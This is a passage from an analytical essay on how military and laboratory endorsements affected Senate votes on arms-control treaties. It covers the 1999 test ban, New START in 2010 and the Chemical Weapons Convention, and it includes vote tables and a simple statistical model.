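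Four of those Republicans then voted for the treaty: John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter. The other 51 voted no. Forty-four Democrats voted yes, and Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who objected to the rushed procedure, voted present. The treaty fell at least 18 votes short. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* calls the debate and vote highly partisan. The earlier procedural vote is good evidence of that, because senators who wanted a delay, and even those who wanted the treaty, would not defy their leader on scheduling.

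The testimony may still have affected the margin, since nine more Republicans voted no than had pledged to by the end of September. Richard Lugar of Indiana announced his opposition the day after the directors appeared. He had managed several arms control treaties on the Senate floor and, as a respected specialist from outside the president's party, could have vouched for this one. He called stewardship unproven and unlikely to be fully working until perhaps 2010. But he did not mention the directors' testimony, and he gave as much attention to weak inspections and the lack of punishment for violators, which the directors could not have reassured him about.

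A stronger charge against the laboratories is that weapons scientists had hurt the treaty's chances earlier, in private. Kyl's group gave undecided Republicans thick briefing books and arranged for experts who opposed the treaty, including weapons scientists, to meet, write to and call them. Kyl had also had Hecker's and Tarter's replies for two years. The directors themselves had said in a joint statement in 1995 that a programme of 500-ton explosions would significantly reduce the technical risks. A doubtful senator could have learned all this long before October 1999.

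Some pledges may well have come from such contacts, but Kyl credits others. *The Real Story* (Kyl 1999), a newspaper article written a week after the vote, names the six former defence secretaries, "led by James R. Schlesinger", and does not mention the serving directors. *Senator Kyl Speech Opposing CTBT* (Kyl 2000) says most senators heeded the six, though it also quotes Robinson twice. Like the directors' testimony, the secretaries' letter came too late to explain the pledges, since it reached the Senate on 6 October. Schlesinger's private briefings are a more likely explanation. Several people involved later said he had persuaded many Republicans, including Lott. Schlesinger had passed the laboratories' doubts about a test ban to Carter in 1978, so senators may have heard those doubts from him in plainer terms than the directors would have used.

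Even this doesn't show that experts created the opposition. Kyl began with senators who already agreed with him, and nobody recorded what each of them believed before the briefings. Many of the 42 would probably have voted against any permanent test ban that Clinton sent them.

### Why a scientist's caution can sound like a no

Levin and Warner applied different standards of proof to the same answers. Levin asked whether the directors would accept stewardship in place of testing, and they said they would. Warner held that senators should reject the treaty if there was "a reasonable doubt" that it served the national interest. Lugar said that anything replacing nuclear tests had to inspire "complete faith". No honest scientist could meet either standard, and Tarter's "excellent chance" fell short.

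The treaty's unlimited duration made this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault that only a nuclear test can resolve. The directors could then say every year that they were 99 per cent sure of getting through the next one without needing a test. But the chance of at least one such fault is about 10 per cent over ten years, 26 per cent over 30 years and 39 per cent over 50. A director can therefore consistently be confident about next year's certificate and worried about a permanent ban.

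Safeguard F was supposed to deal with this. If the fault appeared, the United States would leave the treaty and test, so it would lose the treaty rather than be left with an unreliable weapon. That is a good answer for someone who trusts a future president to withdraw, but someone who agrees with Kissinger that no president would dare still faces the 26 or 39 per cent.

The administration had also raised expectations. When Clinton visited Los Alamos in February 1998, the directors issued a supportive statement, and by September 1999 their names were on the supporters' list. If a senator had been told to expect their support and thought government laboratory employees were under pressure to give it, he or she would naturally take any hesitation as their real view. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, the agreeable endorser's support changed few minds, but a refusal did great damage. The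 directors did not refuse, but their testimony was weaker than the White House had promised. If the White House had presented them from the start as sceptics who could accept the treaty under six conditions, the same testimony might have sounded like a success.

The laboratory directors had good reasons to testify as they did. Their testimony was accurate, they would have to sign a judgement on the warheads each year, and they needed senators to worry enough to pay for the programme. *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis 1999), a government news report on the hearing, describes them as "cautiously optimistic", which seems fair. But any warning that stewardship could fail without more money also gave senators a reason not to rely on it. When Levin pressed him, Tarter replied that he could speak only to whether stewardship would work, and that the treaty was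 the senators' job.

### What later reviews found

Clinton asked Shalikashvili to look for a way to revive the treaty. Shalikashvili's report, published in January 2001, recommended approval and more support for stewardship. It also proposed that the Senate and the administration review the treaty together every ten years after ratification, with withdrawal as an option if they had grave doubts. These reviews would have eased the worry about permanence without reopening talks with other countries. President George W. Bush, who took office that month, opposed the treaty and did not pursue it.

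National Academies experts concluded in 2002 and again in 2012 that the United States could keep its existing warheads safe and reliable without nuclear explosions, provided it put enough money and effort into the work. Browne had told senators nearly the same thing, with the same condition. Laboratory studies, which independent scientists reviewed in 2006, found that most plutonium warhead cores should last at least a century. That made the sudden mass failure that Browne could not rule out in 1999 much less likely.

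The opponents were right about delays. Kyl said in 2000 that stewardship could not succeed without the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore that was over budget and years late. The facility opened in 2009 and did not achieve ignition, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the laser delivers, until 2022. But the laboratories kept certifying the warheads throughout. Into the mid-2020s, the Energy Department still reported that annual assessments had found no technical need for a nuclear test, and laboratory leaders often said they understood the weapons better than their predecessors had when testing was routine.

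President Obama also wanted the treaty approved, as Dunlop and du Preez describe in *The United States and the CTBT*, but the Senate never voted on it again. By his presidency, the laboratory directors could point to many more years of successful certification than Browne, Tarter and Robinson could in 1999. That record is far better evidence that American warheads would last than anything senators heard that year. It does not settle Robinson's other objection, that a rival might gain from tests too small for anyone to detect.

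## What did near-unanimous expert support add to New START in 2010?

President Obama had far more expert support for New START than Clinton had for the test ban, but 26 of the 39 Republicans who voted still opposed it. Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed the treaty in April 2010, and the Senate approved it on 22 December by 71 votes to 26 (Ploughshares Fund, *New Security Consensus Trumps Politics with New START Ratification*, 2010). In 1992, 88 per cent of Republicans had supported START I, which made deeper cuts.

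New START gave each country seven years to come down to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A 2002 agreement had already committed each to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, and neither side had to destroy any. The inspections were more urgent because START I had expired in December 2009, and American inspectors had not been able to visit Russian nuclear bases since.

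### Who vouched for what

| Endorser | Date in 2010 | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | May and June | The Senate should approve the treaty |
| General Kevin Chilton, head of Strategic Command | June and July | The permitted force is large enough, and Russia could not gain a significant advantage by cheating undetected |
| Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, head of the Missile Defense Agency | June | The treaty does not limit American missile defence plans |
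| Seven former commanders of nuclear forces | 14 July | The treaty will improve national security |
| The three laboratory directors | 1 December | The revised weapons budget is adequate |
| Mullen, for all the chiefs | December | The Senate should approve the treaty soon |

Chilton's testimony was the most directly relevant to whether the treaty was safe. Carl Levin, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, quoted it at length in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). Strategic Command had analysed the options during the negotiations, and Chilton said the agreed limits met the existing deterrence guidance, which dated from George W. Bush's presidency. This was reassuring because it meant Obama had not lowered the standard to fit the treaty. But Chilton had helped choose the limits, so nobody could have expected him to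 call them too low.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to Congress that he, the chiefs and Chilton believed Russia could not cheat on a militarily significant scale, partly because of the inspections and partly because American forces would be hard to destroy. A country that can retaliate from hidden submarines has less to fear from a few dozen extra warheads in its rival's arsenal.

Opponents thought 18 inspections a year were too few. Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican, calculated that it would take more than 40 years to inspect all 800 launchers the treaty allowed Russia. But inspectors do not have to see every missile to catch large-scale cheating. Ten of the 18 inspections could check the warheads on deployed missiles. If one missile in five carried more warheads than Russia had declared, ten random checks would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile, provided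 Russia could not hide the extra warheads with a day's notice.

The retired commanders had led Strategic Air Command or Strategic Command at various times between 1981 and 2004. In a letter reproduced by Kristensen (2010), a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, the commanders accepted that the treaty left out short-range weapons, but said it would let inspectors count the warheads on individual Russian missiles, which satellites could not do. They also said the United States could keep 240 submarine missiles, up to 420 land-based missiles and up to 60 bombers. That adds up to 720, which is 20 over the treaty's limit, so the Pentagon still had to decide how many land-based missiles and bombers to keep.

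These officers' support was more informative than Chilton's because they had no superior to please. Kristensen wrote that nobody could accuse them of being peaceniks, although General Lee Butler had been calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons since the 1990s.

In his December letter, Mullen warned about the consequences of waiting. Without inspections, he wrote, the country might eventually have to divert scarce resources from other priorities to keep track of Russian forces. A senator could accept this and still think the treaty had flaws. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *In New Letter, Admiral Mullen Reiterates Military's Unanimous Call* presents the letter as the view of the whole military leadership. Senator Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, read part of it aloud two days after Mullen wrote it.

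### What the laboratory directors endorsed

The directors' letter of 1 December endorsed the budget. Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on Foreign Relations, had written to them that week to ask what they thought of the administration's updated spending plan, according to *The START Treaty* (2010), from his office. George Miller of Livermore, Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos and Paul Hommert of Sandia replied that they were "very pleased" with it. In passages quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, they said the money would sustain the arsenal within the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads "with adequate confidence and acceptable risk". They addressed the treaty only as the source of that limit, and left it to others to judge whether the United States should accept it and whether Russia would respect it.

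Lugar had asked a much easier question than the one the directors faced in 1999, because New START did not take away any of their tools and the updated plan gave them more money. Their answer was still careful, and senators on both sides again used parts of it. On 22 December John Kerry, the chairman of Foreign Relations, read out the sentence about adequate support. Jon Kyl, who had organised the opposition to the test ban and was now the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, quoted the directors' remark that the work would need "sustained attention and continued refinement", which he took as a sign that costs would rise. Both speeches are in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010).

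Ten former laboratory directors, including Harold Agnew, who had lobbied Carter against a test ban in 1978, were less content. On 19 May they wrote to Gates and Energy Secretary Steven Chu that they saw "serious shortfalls" in staff, facilities, basic science and the inspection of warheads. They also disliked the administration's preference for refurbishing or reusing old warhead parts over replacing them with new designs. Senator John McCain raised this letter when the serving directors testified in July, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported. Thomas D'Agostino, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, answered the complaint about policy by saying that the directors would still study every approach, including replacement, and make recommendations on technical grounds alone.

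Lugar's office listed the witnesses at the Foreign Relations Committee's treaty hearings from April to June, and none of the ten retired weapons scientists was among them. The committee did hear from former secretaries of state and defence and former national security advisers. The hearings can fairly be criticised for leaving out the scientists, who were the most likely to raise technical objections. Senators had the scientists' complaints only in writing, and could not ask them whether the extra money in November had resolved those complaints.

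### How the budget became part of the bargain

On 15 December 2009, before there was a treaty, 41 senators, including every Republican, wrote to Obama about nuclear modernisation, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (2010) for 30 November. They wanted money, starting with the 2011 budget, for a programme to renew the warheads and the ageing plants that serviced them. Forty-one votes were more than enough to defeat a treaty, so Obama had to take the letter seriously. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who voted no, later said that modernisation "certainly became a condition in order to have a treaty".

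Congress had also required a ten-year spending plan, called the 1251 report after the section of the law that required it. In May 2010 the administration proposed $80 billion for the weapons laboratories and plants. Kyl and Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who had worked with him on the issue all year, wrote a memo to their Republican colleagues, *Progress in Defining Nuclear Modernization Requirements* (Kyl and Corker, 2010). They argued that about $70 billion of the $80 billion would only keep existing operations running. As evidence that the plan fell short, they quoted Anastasio, who had told the Armed Services Committee in July that he was concerned because much of the increase would not arrive until the second half of the decade.

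On 17 November the administration raised the total to between $85.4 billion and $86.2 billion. It added $4.1 billion over the first five years:

| Purpose | Extra money, 2012–2016 |
|---|---|
| Other buildings and maintenance | About $1.7 billion |
| Contractors' pensions | $1.1 billion |
| Work on the warheads | About $1.0 billion |
| Two large plants for plutonium and uranium | $340 million |

Two weeks later Anastasio and the other directors said they were very pleased. Anastasio had helped senators argue for more money and then assured them that the new amount was enough.

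The directors' approval gave senators little evidence about whether the treaty was safe. The directors were commenting on what Kreps and colleagues call the side payment, and they had good reason to welcome it whatever the treaty contained. But they knew better than anyone in the Senate what it cost to maintain a warhead, and a Republican who had made modernisation a condition needed somebody to confirm that Obama had met it. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Budget More Than Enough to Maintain Arsenal and Modernize Complex* (2010) cited the letter as that confirmation, arguing that it should end any doubts about the budget.

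Senators had other sources of expertise besides the letter. D'Agostino (2010) wrote in the Washington Times that his agency had given them and their staff access to its scientists and sites, and had lent a laboratory employee to a leading senator's office.

Kyl and Corker still wanted assurances that Congress would provide the money. On 16 December four senior members of the Appropriations Committee, two from each party, told Obama that they supported both the treaty and the full plan. They asked him to protect the funds from any limit on non-defence spending. Obama replied on 20 December that he would treat the funds the same way as defence spending and pursue the programme for as long as he was president.

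### Whom the Republican supporters cited

Lamar Alexander, one of the four appropriators and Corker's fellow senator from Tennessee, announced his vote for the treaty the day after Obama's reply, in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010). He gave the $85 billion plan as one of his main reasons and said that cutting warheads without it could leave the country with "a collection of wet matches". He cited military leaders for the claim that the treaty would not interfere with missile defence, and also relied on the last six Republican secretaries of state.

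Five of those secretaries, including Henry Kissinger and Colin Powell, had published a joint article on 2 December, which Alexander put into the record. They cited Chilton and the seven retired commanders on the size of the force. They also pointed out that a Republican president had originally appointed Gates, Mullen and O'Reilly, which was a good answer to anyone who thought the officers were simply loyal to Obama. Through the article, some Republicans heard the generals' views from senior figures in their own party.

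Corker gave more weight to the modernisation funding. He said the country would not have the modernisation commitments without the treaty, and that the whole package made his decision very easy. He had also talked to the laboratory directors, but he did so to find gaps in the modernisation programme.

Alexander and Corker also had a local interest. One of the two big plants in the plan, a uranium facility costing between $4.2 billion and $6.5 billion, was to be built at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the state they both represented. Alexander remarked that none of the facilities was in Arizona, so Kyl could not be seeking money for his own state, but that defense didn't apply to Alexander himself. The local interest makes the two Tennessee senators' votes weaker evidence that the treaty was safe, though it doesn't show that either man voted for the treaty to get the plant.

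Susan Collins of Maine attended seven Armed Services hearings, where the witnesses included Mullen, Chilton and the three directors, and sought advice from Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser. On 3 December she wrote to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton that she still could not support the treaty. She welcomed the extra $4.1 billion, and the administration had answered many of her questions about inspections. Her remaining objection was that the treaty ignored short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had about 3,800 and the United States fewer than 500.

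Clinton and Gates promised in writing to seek reductions in those weapons, and argued that Russia would probably refuse to discuss them if New START failed. Collins, for whom the generals' endorsement and the budget had not been enough, announced her support on 20 December. In the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4904, as Modified* (2010), she lists the officers among the witnesses she heard but ends with a one-sentence appeal from former President George H. W. Bush.

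Johnny Isakson of Georgia thanked Kerry and Lugar for amendments that had settled his party's concerns about missile defence and modernisation. He did not name an officer or a scientist in his closing remarks.

Lugar made the strongest appeal to military authority. In the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010) for 15 December, he told the Senate that it would be "extraordinary" to reject an unequivocal military opinion on nuclear deterrence. He had opposed the test ban in 1999 but had supported New START from the beginning, so he was trying to persuade others.

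### Why the same testimony left 26 senators unmoved

Kyl had obtained much of what he wanted and still voted no. He argued that the country needed to modernise its weapons whether or not the Senate approved the treaty, and he could quote D'Agostino, the official in charge of the programme, saying the same. If that was right, a senator could accept the modernisation funding and reject the treaty. Lugar thought this unrealistic. He had said in November, "We're unlikely to have either the treaty or modernization unless we get real".

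Kyl also complained that the increase was less generous than it looked. About a quarter of the $4.1 billion would pay for pensions, and the new plan delayed full operation of the two big plants by one to two years, to 2023 and 2024. He was right about both, but fixing them would hardly have satisfied him, because he considered the treaty and the budget separate questions.

Other opponents raised worries that the officers could not settle. Kirk feared that Russia would threaten to leave the treaty if the United States improved its missile defences, and that presidents would slow that work to keep Russia in. He based part of his case on what O'Reilly's own agency had told him, that interceptors once planned for Poland could have stopped an Iranian missile aimed at the United States, which the first three stages of Obama's replacement plan could not do. O'Reilly could testify that the treaty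 did not constrain American plans, but he had no special knowledge of how a future president would respond to a Russian threat.

Lugar answered Kirk better than any general could have, by pointing out that Moscow had made a similar threat when it signed START I. It stayed in that treaty even after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty and deployed interceptors in Alaska and California.

John Cornyn of Texas objected to the treaty's treatment of missile defence, inspections and short-range weapons. He also called the treaty a symptom of a timid foreign policy. An endorsement from Strategic Command was unlikely to change the mind of a senator who distrusted the president's foreign policy as a whole.

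### Did the endorsements or the money win the votes?

With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes. All 58 Democrats and independents voted yes, so it needed seven Republicans and got 13. It would have failed if seven of the 13 had voted the other way.

The timing suggests that the military endorsements alone could not have won those seven. Mullen, Chilton, O'Reilly and the retired commanders had all endorsed the treaty by mid-July. Four months later, Kyl and Corker were still telling Republicans that it was hard to judge the spending plan until the administration resolved their concerns. The administration then made further promises, and Alexander and Corker named the money as a reason for their votes.

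Two of the 13, Corker and Isakson, had already backed the treaty on 16 September, when they joined Lugar and the Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee in a 14 to 4 vote to approve it. That was two months before the November increase and well before the directors' letter, so neither can explain their committee votes. But the administration had already offered the $80 billion plan, and Vice President Biden wrote to Kerry about the budget the day before the committee vote. Kyl and Corker cite Biden's letter as evidence that the administration agreed it would have to revise its figures.

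Floor speeches also show only the reasons that senators chose to give. A Republican who trusted Chilton might have preferred to talk about the $85 billion because the party had won it from Obama, and one who wanted the money might have cited the generals because that sounded more dignified. The money probably did more than the endorsements to bring in the last few Republicans. Obama had promised it to persuade Kyl and failed, but Corker and Alexander knew the subject nearly as well as Kyl and could tell their colleagues that the president had met the party's terms.

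The larger budget for the laboratories would have helped much less if the military had opposed the treaty. Missile defence was a central Republican objection, and Alexander relied on officers to answer it. If O'Reilly had testified that the treaty would constrain American interceptors, or Chilton that 1,550 warheads were too few, more money for the laboratories would not have resolved those objections. Nearly everyone expected the serving officers to support the treaty, so their support persuaded few people, but without it the treaty would probably have lost more than the six votes it had to spare.

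In early 2012 the administration put off the plutonium plant at Los Alamos for five years, and several lawmakers accused it of breaking its side of the bargain, according to Physics Today's *Lab directors, lawmakers worry about delays to weapons program* (2012). The three laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command said the lack of a long-range plan made them uneasy. The treaty was already in force, so senators could no longer withhold their consent. New START expired in February 2026 with no long-term agreement ready to replace it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains.

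## How much have endorsements moved votes?

The Joint Chiefs supported all 12 treaties in the table below. Eleven reached a vote, and Republican support for those ranged from 7 to 100 per cent. The chiefs' endorsement may have been necessary every time, but because they endorsed every treaty, it can't explain why nearly every Republican voted for one and only four voted for another.

| Treaty | Vote | President's party | Chiefs | Laboratory directors | Former officials against | Tally | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
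|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 1963 | D | For, with safeguards | Split | Teller, Strauss | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Non-Proliferation | 1969 | D, then R | For | – | – | 83–15 | 88% | 80% |
| ABM | 1972 | R | For | – | – | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
| SALT II | None | D | For | – | Rowny | – | – | – |
| INF | 1988 | R | For | – | Rogers | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Conventional Forces in Europe | 1991 | R | For | – | – | 90–4 | 100% | 90% |
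| START I | 1992 | R | For | – | – | 93–6 | 98% | 88% |
| START II | 1996 | R, then D | For | – | – | 87–4 | 100% | 91% |
| Chemical Weapons | 1997 | R, then D | For | – | Four former defence secretaries | 74–26 | 100% | 53% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1999 | D | For | For, with conditions | Six former defence secretaries | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003 | R | For | – | – | 95–0 | 100% | 100% |
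| New START | 2010 | D | For | Backed the budget | – | 71–26 | 100% | 33% |

Where two parties appear, a president from one signed the treaty and a president from the other was in office for the vote. A dash in the columns for directors and former officials means nobody in that group played a prominent part. The European treaty limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, while START II and the Moscow Treaty further cut long-range nuclear forces.

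Most of the party percentages come from Kreps and colleagues, whose article disagrees with the official records in several places. They date the Non-Proliferation vote to 1970, but it took place in March 1969, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 16*. They date the European treaty vote a year late, since the U.S. Senate lists it under November 1991, and the START I vote two years late. They record the Moscow Treaty vote as 94–0 in 2002, but it was 95–0 in March 2003, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress*. For New START, they give 71–24 in the text and the correct count, 71–26, in the table. They also put Democratic support at only 90 per cent in the table, but ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* shows that no Democrat voted no.

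The main pattern holds after the corrections. Democrats mostly voted yes whoever was president. Republicans mostly voted yes on treaties that a Republican president had signed, though barely on the chemical weapons ban. Their support for treaties signed by Democratic presidents fell steeply after the 1960s.

### Treaties the chiefs would have opposed

Measuring how much the chiefs' support affects Senate votes would require comparing treaties they backed with treaties they opposed. The table includes none that they opposed, because presidents dropped such treaties or changed them before the Senate voted, as Kennedy did when he settled for a limited test ban.

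Suppose presidents consider 20 treaties and the chiefs dislike eight of them. The presidents abandon five of the eight and rewrite the other three until the chiefs agree. Fifteen treaties then reach the Senate, all with the chiefs' support, and 14 pass. The approval rate for endorsed treaties is 93 per cent, but nobody knows how the Senate would have voted on the five abandoned treaties.

The missing cases could make the chiefs' influence look smaller or larger than it is. If the Senate would have rejected all five because the chiefs opposed them, the chiefs have far more influence than the votes show. But the chiefs and senators may dislike the same treaties, such as ones that are hard to verify. The Senate might then have rejected the five anyway, and the chiefs mostly approve treaties that would have passed without their support.

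Failed treaties are also rare. Jeong (2020), in *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification*, points out that presidents are unlikely to submit a treaty without overwhelming support, and counts only seven that the Senate has rejected since it turned down the Treaty of Versailles in 1920. Others, such as SALT II, fail without a vote, so a count of roll calls misses them.

### How the same senators voted on different treaties

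Following individual senators from one treaty to the next avoids some of these problems, and it shows that a few of them opposed almost every treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* lists the five who voted against the INF Treaty in 1988: Jesse Helms, Gordon Humphrey, Steve Symms, Malcolm Wallop and the Democrat Ernest Hollings. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* shows that Humphrey's successor, Bob Smith, and the other four all voted against START I in 1992. Helms and Smith also voted against START II. Helms therefore opposed all three treaties, each endorsed by a different chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

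Larry Craig of Idaho was more flexible. He opposed START I but appears among the supporters of START II in the Congressional Record.

Other senators changed in the opposite direction. Six Republicans who had voted for START I also voted on New START 18 years later. Four of them, Charles Grassley, Orrin Hatch, John McCain and Mitch McConnell, opposed New START, although the chiefs backed both treaties and New START made smaller cuts. The other two, Thad Cochran and Richard Lugar, supported it. Richard Shelby of Alabama voted for START I as a Democrat and against New START as a Republican.

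Few people had expected this in April 2010. According to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, the treaty had looked like a "no brainer", and it later won the support of the military leadership and nearly every former Republican secretary of state and defence.

The four who switched may have trusted a Republican president's judgement of Moscow more than a Democratic one's, as Kreps and colleagues' model predicts. They may also have wanted to deny Obama a victory, or have cared about missile defence, which was hardly an issue in 1992. Whatever their reasons, the chiefs' support did not outweigh them.

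### The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, is a useful case because it almost failed and then passed within eight months, while the serving chiefs supported it throughout. Republican administrations had negotiated and signed it. The United States had already decided in 1985 to destroy its own stockpile, so the convention mainly required other countries to do the same. The chiefs were giving up very little, so their support can't have surprised anyone.

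*U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* (Parachini 1997) describes both attempts to get the convention approved. John Parachini had chaired a coalition that campaigned for it, so he was close to the events but not neutral. In September 1996 Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, wrote to Majority Leader Trent Lott that he had reservations about the convention. The letter crippled the first attempt. Many Republicans did not want to give Clinton a success while Dole was behind in the race.

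In the spring of 1997 the administration tried again. It published a letter of support from 17 retired senior commanders, including several former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs. The former defence secretaries James Schlesinger, Donald Rumsfeld and Caspar Weinberger testified against the convention, and Dick Cheney opposed it in writing.

With all 45 Democrats in favour, the convention needed 22 Republicans. A week before the vote, its opponents thought they could defeat it, and its supporters counted 15 to 20 undecided Republicans. Then Dole appeared with Clinton and a group of military leaders to endorse it, saying that the 28 conditions senators had negotiated met his concerns. Many Republicans had said they would stay undecided until Lott announced his position, and he waited until the last day of debate to say he would vote yes. Twenty-nine Republicans voted for the convention and 26 against,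 according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*. If opponents did have the 34 votes needed to defeat it a week earlier, at least eight senators changed their minds.

Parachini thinks the retired commanders' letter successfully answered the charge that the convention would endanger American troops, but he credits Dole and Lott with showing undecided Republicans that it was politically safe to vote yes. The timing supports him, since Dole's position changed between the two attempts while the serving military's stayed the same. However, the comparison can't fully separate Dole's influence from the military's, because the letter was also new in 1997 and Dole chose to make his announcement beside officers.

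In return for letting the convention out of the Foreign Relations Committee, which he chaired, Helms got the administration to agree to merge independent foreign policy agencies into the State Department, as he had wanted for two years. A favour so unrelated to defence might have discredited an endorser, but Helms never endorsed the convention and voted against it.

The test ban came to a vote 30 months later, under the same president. The Senate had one fewer Republican because Bob Smith had temporarily left the party. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower 2008) compares the two because much else was similar, including the main people involved and the activity of outside groups.

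| | Chemical weapons, 1997 | Test ban, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving chiefs | For | For |
| Former defence secretaries against | Four | Six |
| Republican majority leader | For | Against |
| Conditions | 28 | Usual conditions ruled out |
| Deadline | Convention about to take effect | None |
| Affected industry | For | No equivalent |
| Republicans in favour | 29 of 55 | 4 of 54 |

Of the 29 Republicans who supported the chemical weapons ban, 27 were still in the Senate for the test ban vote in October 1999. Only four of them voted for it, and no other Republican did. The chiefs endorsed both treaties, so their endorsement cannot explain why the other 23 supported only the chemical weapons ban.

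Bower's explanation is that a treaty needs steady presidential leadership and a champion in the Senate who can win over undecided colleagues. That fits Lott's part in 1997. But the two treaties also differed in substance. The United States was already giving up chemical weapons, while the test ban would have taken away a tool that the laboratories relied on. Parachini noticed this two years before the vote, writing that military support for the test ban was "softer" and that active support from the laboratories would be critical.

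### The Law of the Sea Convention, 2012

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea sets rules for navigation, fishing and mining. It isn't in the table because it doesn't limit weapons, but it shows what happened when the military made an unusually strong effort to support a treaty. On 14 June 2012 six serving four-star officers told the Foreign Relations Committee that the United States should join. They were the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the Navy and Coast Guard, and the commanders responsible for the Pacific, North America and military transport.

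By 16 July, 34 senators, all Republicans, had said they would vote no, just enough to block the convention. John Kerry, who chaired the committee, never brought it to a vote.

The officers wanted the convention chiefly because it would give the Navy's right to sail through other countries' waters a firmer legal basis. Many opponents did not dispute that, but they objected to letting foreign institutions regulate American businesses and to paying an international body a share of the revenue from some offshore oil and gas, a subject on which military officers had no special authority. Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte, whose announcement brought the count to 34, called protecting the Navy's navigation rights an admirable aim but thought the convention went much too far beyond it.

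The officers' support was also expected, since Navy leaders had favoured joining for years. Like the agreeable endorsers in the earlier Bayes' rule example, they could change few minds by saying yes. Some of the 34 had probably decided before the hearing.

The episode is good evidence that united military support isn't enough. The testimony may still have had some effect. Thirteen of the Senate's 47 Republicans had not declared against the convention by then, and nobody knows how many of them would have done so if the admirals had not testified.

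### What roll-call statistics can measure

Jeong studied whether senators follow their states' opinion on arms control. National polls include too few people from each state to measure state opinion reliably, so he used a two-step statistical method. First, he estimated how support for a treaty varied with sex, age, race, education and features of the state, such as how it had voted for president. Then he combined those estimates with census figures on each state's mix of people to estimate support in that state.

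Three polls from November and December 2010 provided 2,809 usable answers about New START. Estimated support ranged from about 57 per cent in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80 per cent in Hawaii and Connecticut. Jeong compared these estimates with the votes of the 97 senators who voted on the treaty. Senators from more supportive states were more likely to vote yes, with a coefficient of 1.49, where zero would mean no relationship. But ideology predicted the votes very well, and when he added a measure of each senator's ideology, the coefficient for state support fell to 0.10, with a standard error of 0.78, which is indistinguishable from zero.

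Jeong found the same result for the test ban. State opinion had a coefficient of 0.87 by itself, but was not statistically significant once he included ideology. The one Democrat who did not vote for that treaty was Robert Byrd, who answered "present", as a copy of the debate kept by the Federation of American Scientists shows. Jeong mistakenly names Daniel Patrick Moynihan.

Jeong concludes that public opinion matters indirectly, because voters elect senators who share their outlook. That is plausible, since ideology and state opinion were strongly correlated in 2010. However, a majority favoured New START in every state, so all 26 opponents voted against what most of their constituents wanted. Arkansas and Oklahoma had the same level of support, but Arkansas's two Democratic senators voted yes and Oklahoma's two Republicans voted no.

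The ideology scores are also imperfect because they come from senators' votes on every subject, so a senator who votes with party leaders out of loyalty will look ideological. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* uses similar data and argues that ideology doesn't fully explain the opposition to New START. It puts more weight on polarisation and elections, and suggests that Obama won a few moderate Republicans by holding the vote after the November midterms. The events of 1996 and 1997 fit that argument. But senators approved START I by 93 to 6 a month before a presidential election, so elections seem to do most harm when the other party holds the White House.

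None of this work measures what an endorsement did, and studying a single vote this way could not do so. Jeong's models have roughly this form:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b x_i)}}$$

$P_i$ is the chance that senator $i$ votes yes, $x_i$ is that senator's ideology and $b$ is how much ideology matters. Everything that was the same for all senators goes into $a$, including the treaty's text, the president's campaign and the chairman's testimony. All 97 senators had the same endorsement from the chiefs in 2010, so comparing them can't separate the endorsement's effect from the rest of $a$.

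The formula suggests that an endorsement would matter most for senators who are about equally likely to vote yes or no. Suppose, as an invented example, that an endorsement raises $a$ by 1. A 50 per cent chance of voting yes would rise to 73 per cent, but a 5 per cent chance would rise only to about 13 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance to 98. Even a powerful endorsement can therefore change few votes if hardly any senators are near 50 per cent.

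That was apparently the situation by the day of the 1999 vote. Jeong's score for how badly each model fits the test ban vote was 121 without ideology and 17 with it, so ideology separated the yes votes from the no votes almost perfectly. More senators may have been doubtful earlier in the year, before Jon Kyl started collecting pledges, but no roll call recorded what they thought then.

### Experiments on the public

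Researchers can make up for the missing treaties by randomly assigning people to read invented endorsements. Golby, Dropp and Feaver did this in their survey experiment on using force abroad, in which military backing raised support by 3 points. Because chance decided who read which message, the difference must be due to either the endorsement or sampling error. Studies of treaty votes can't isolate an endorsement's effect in this way.

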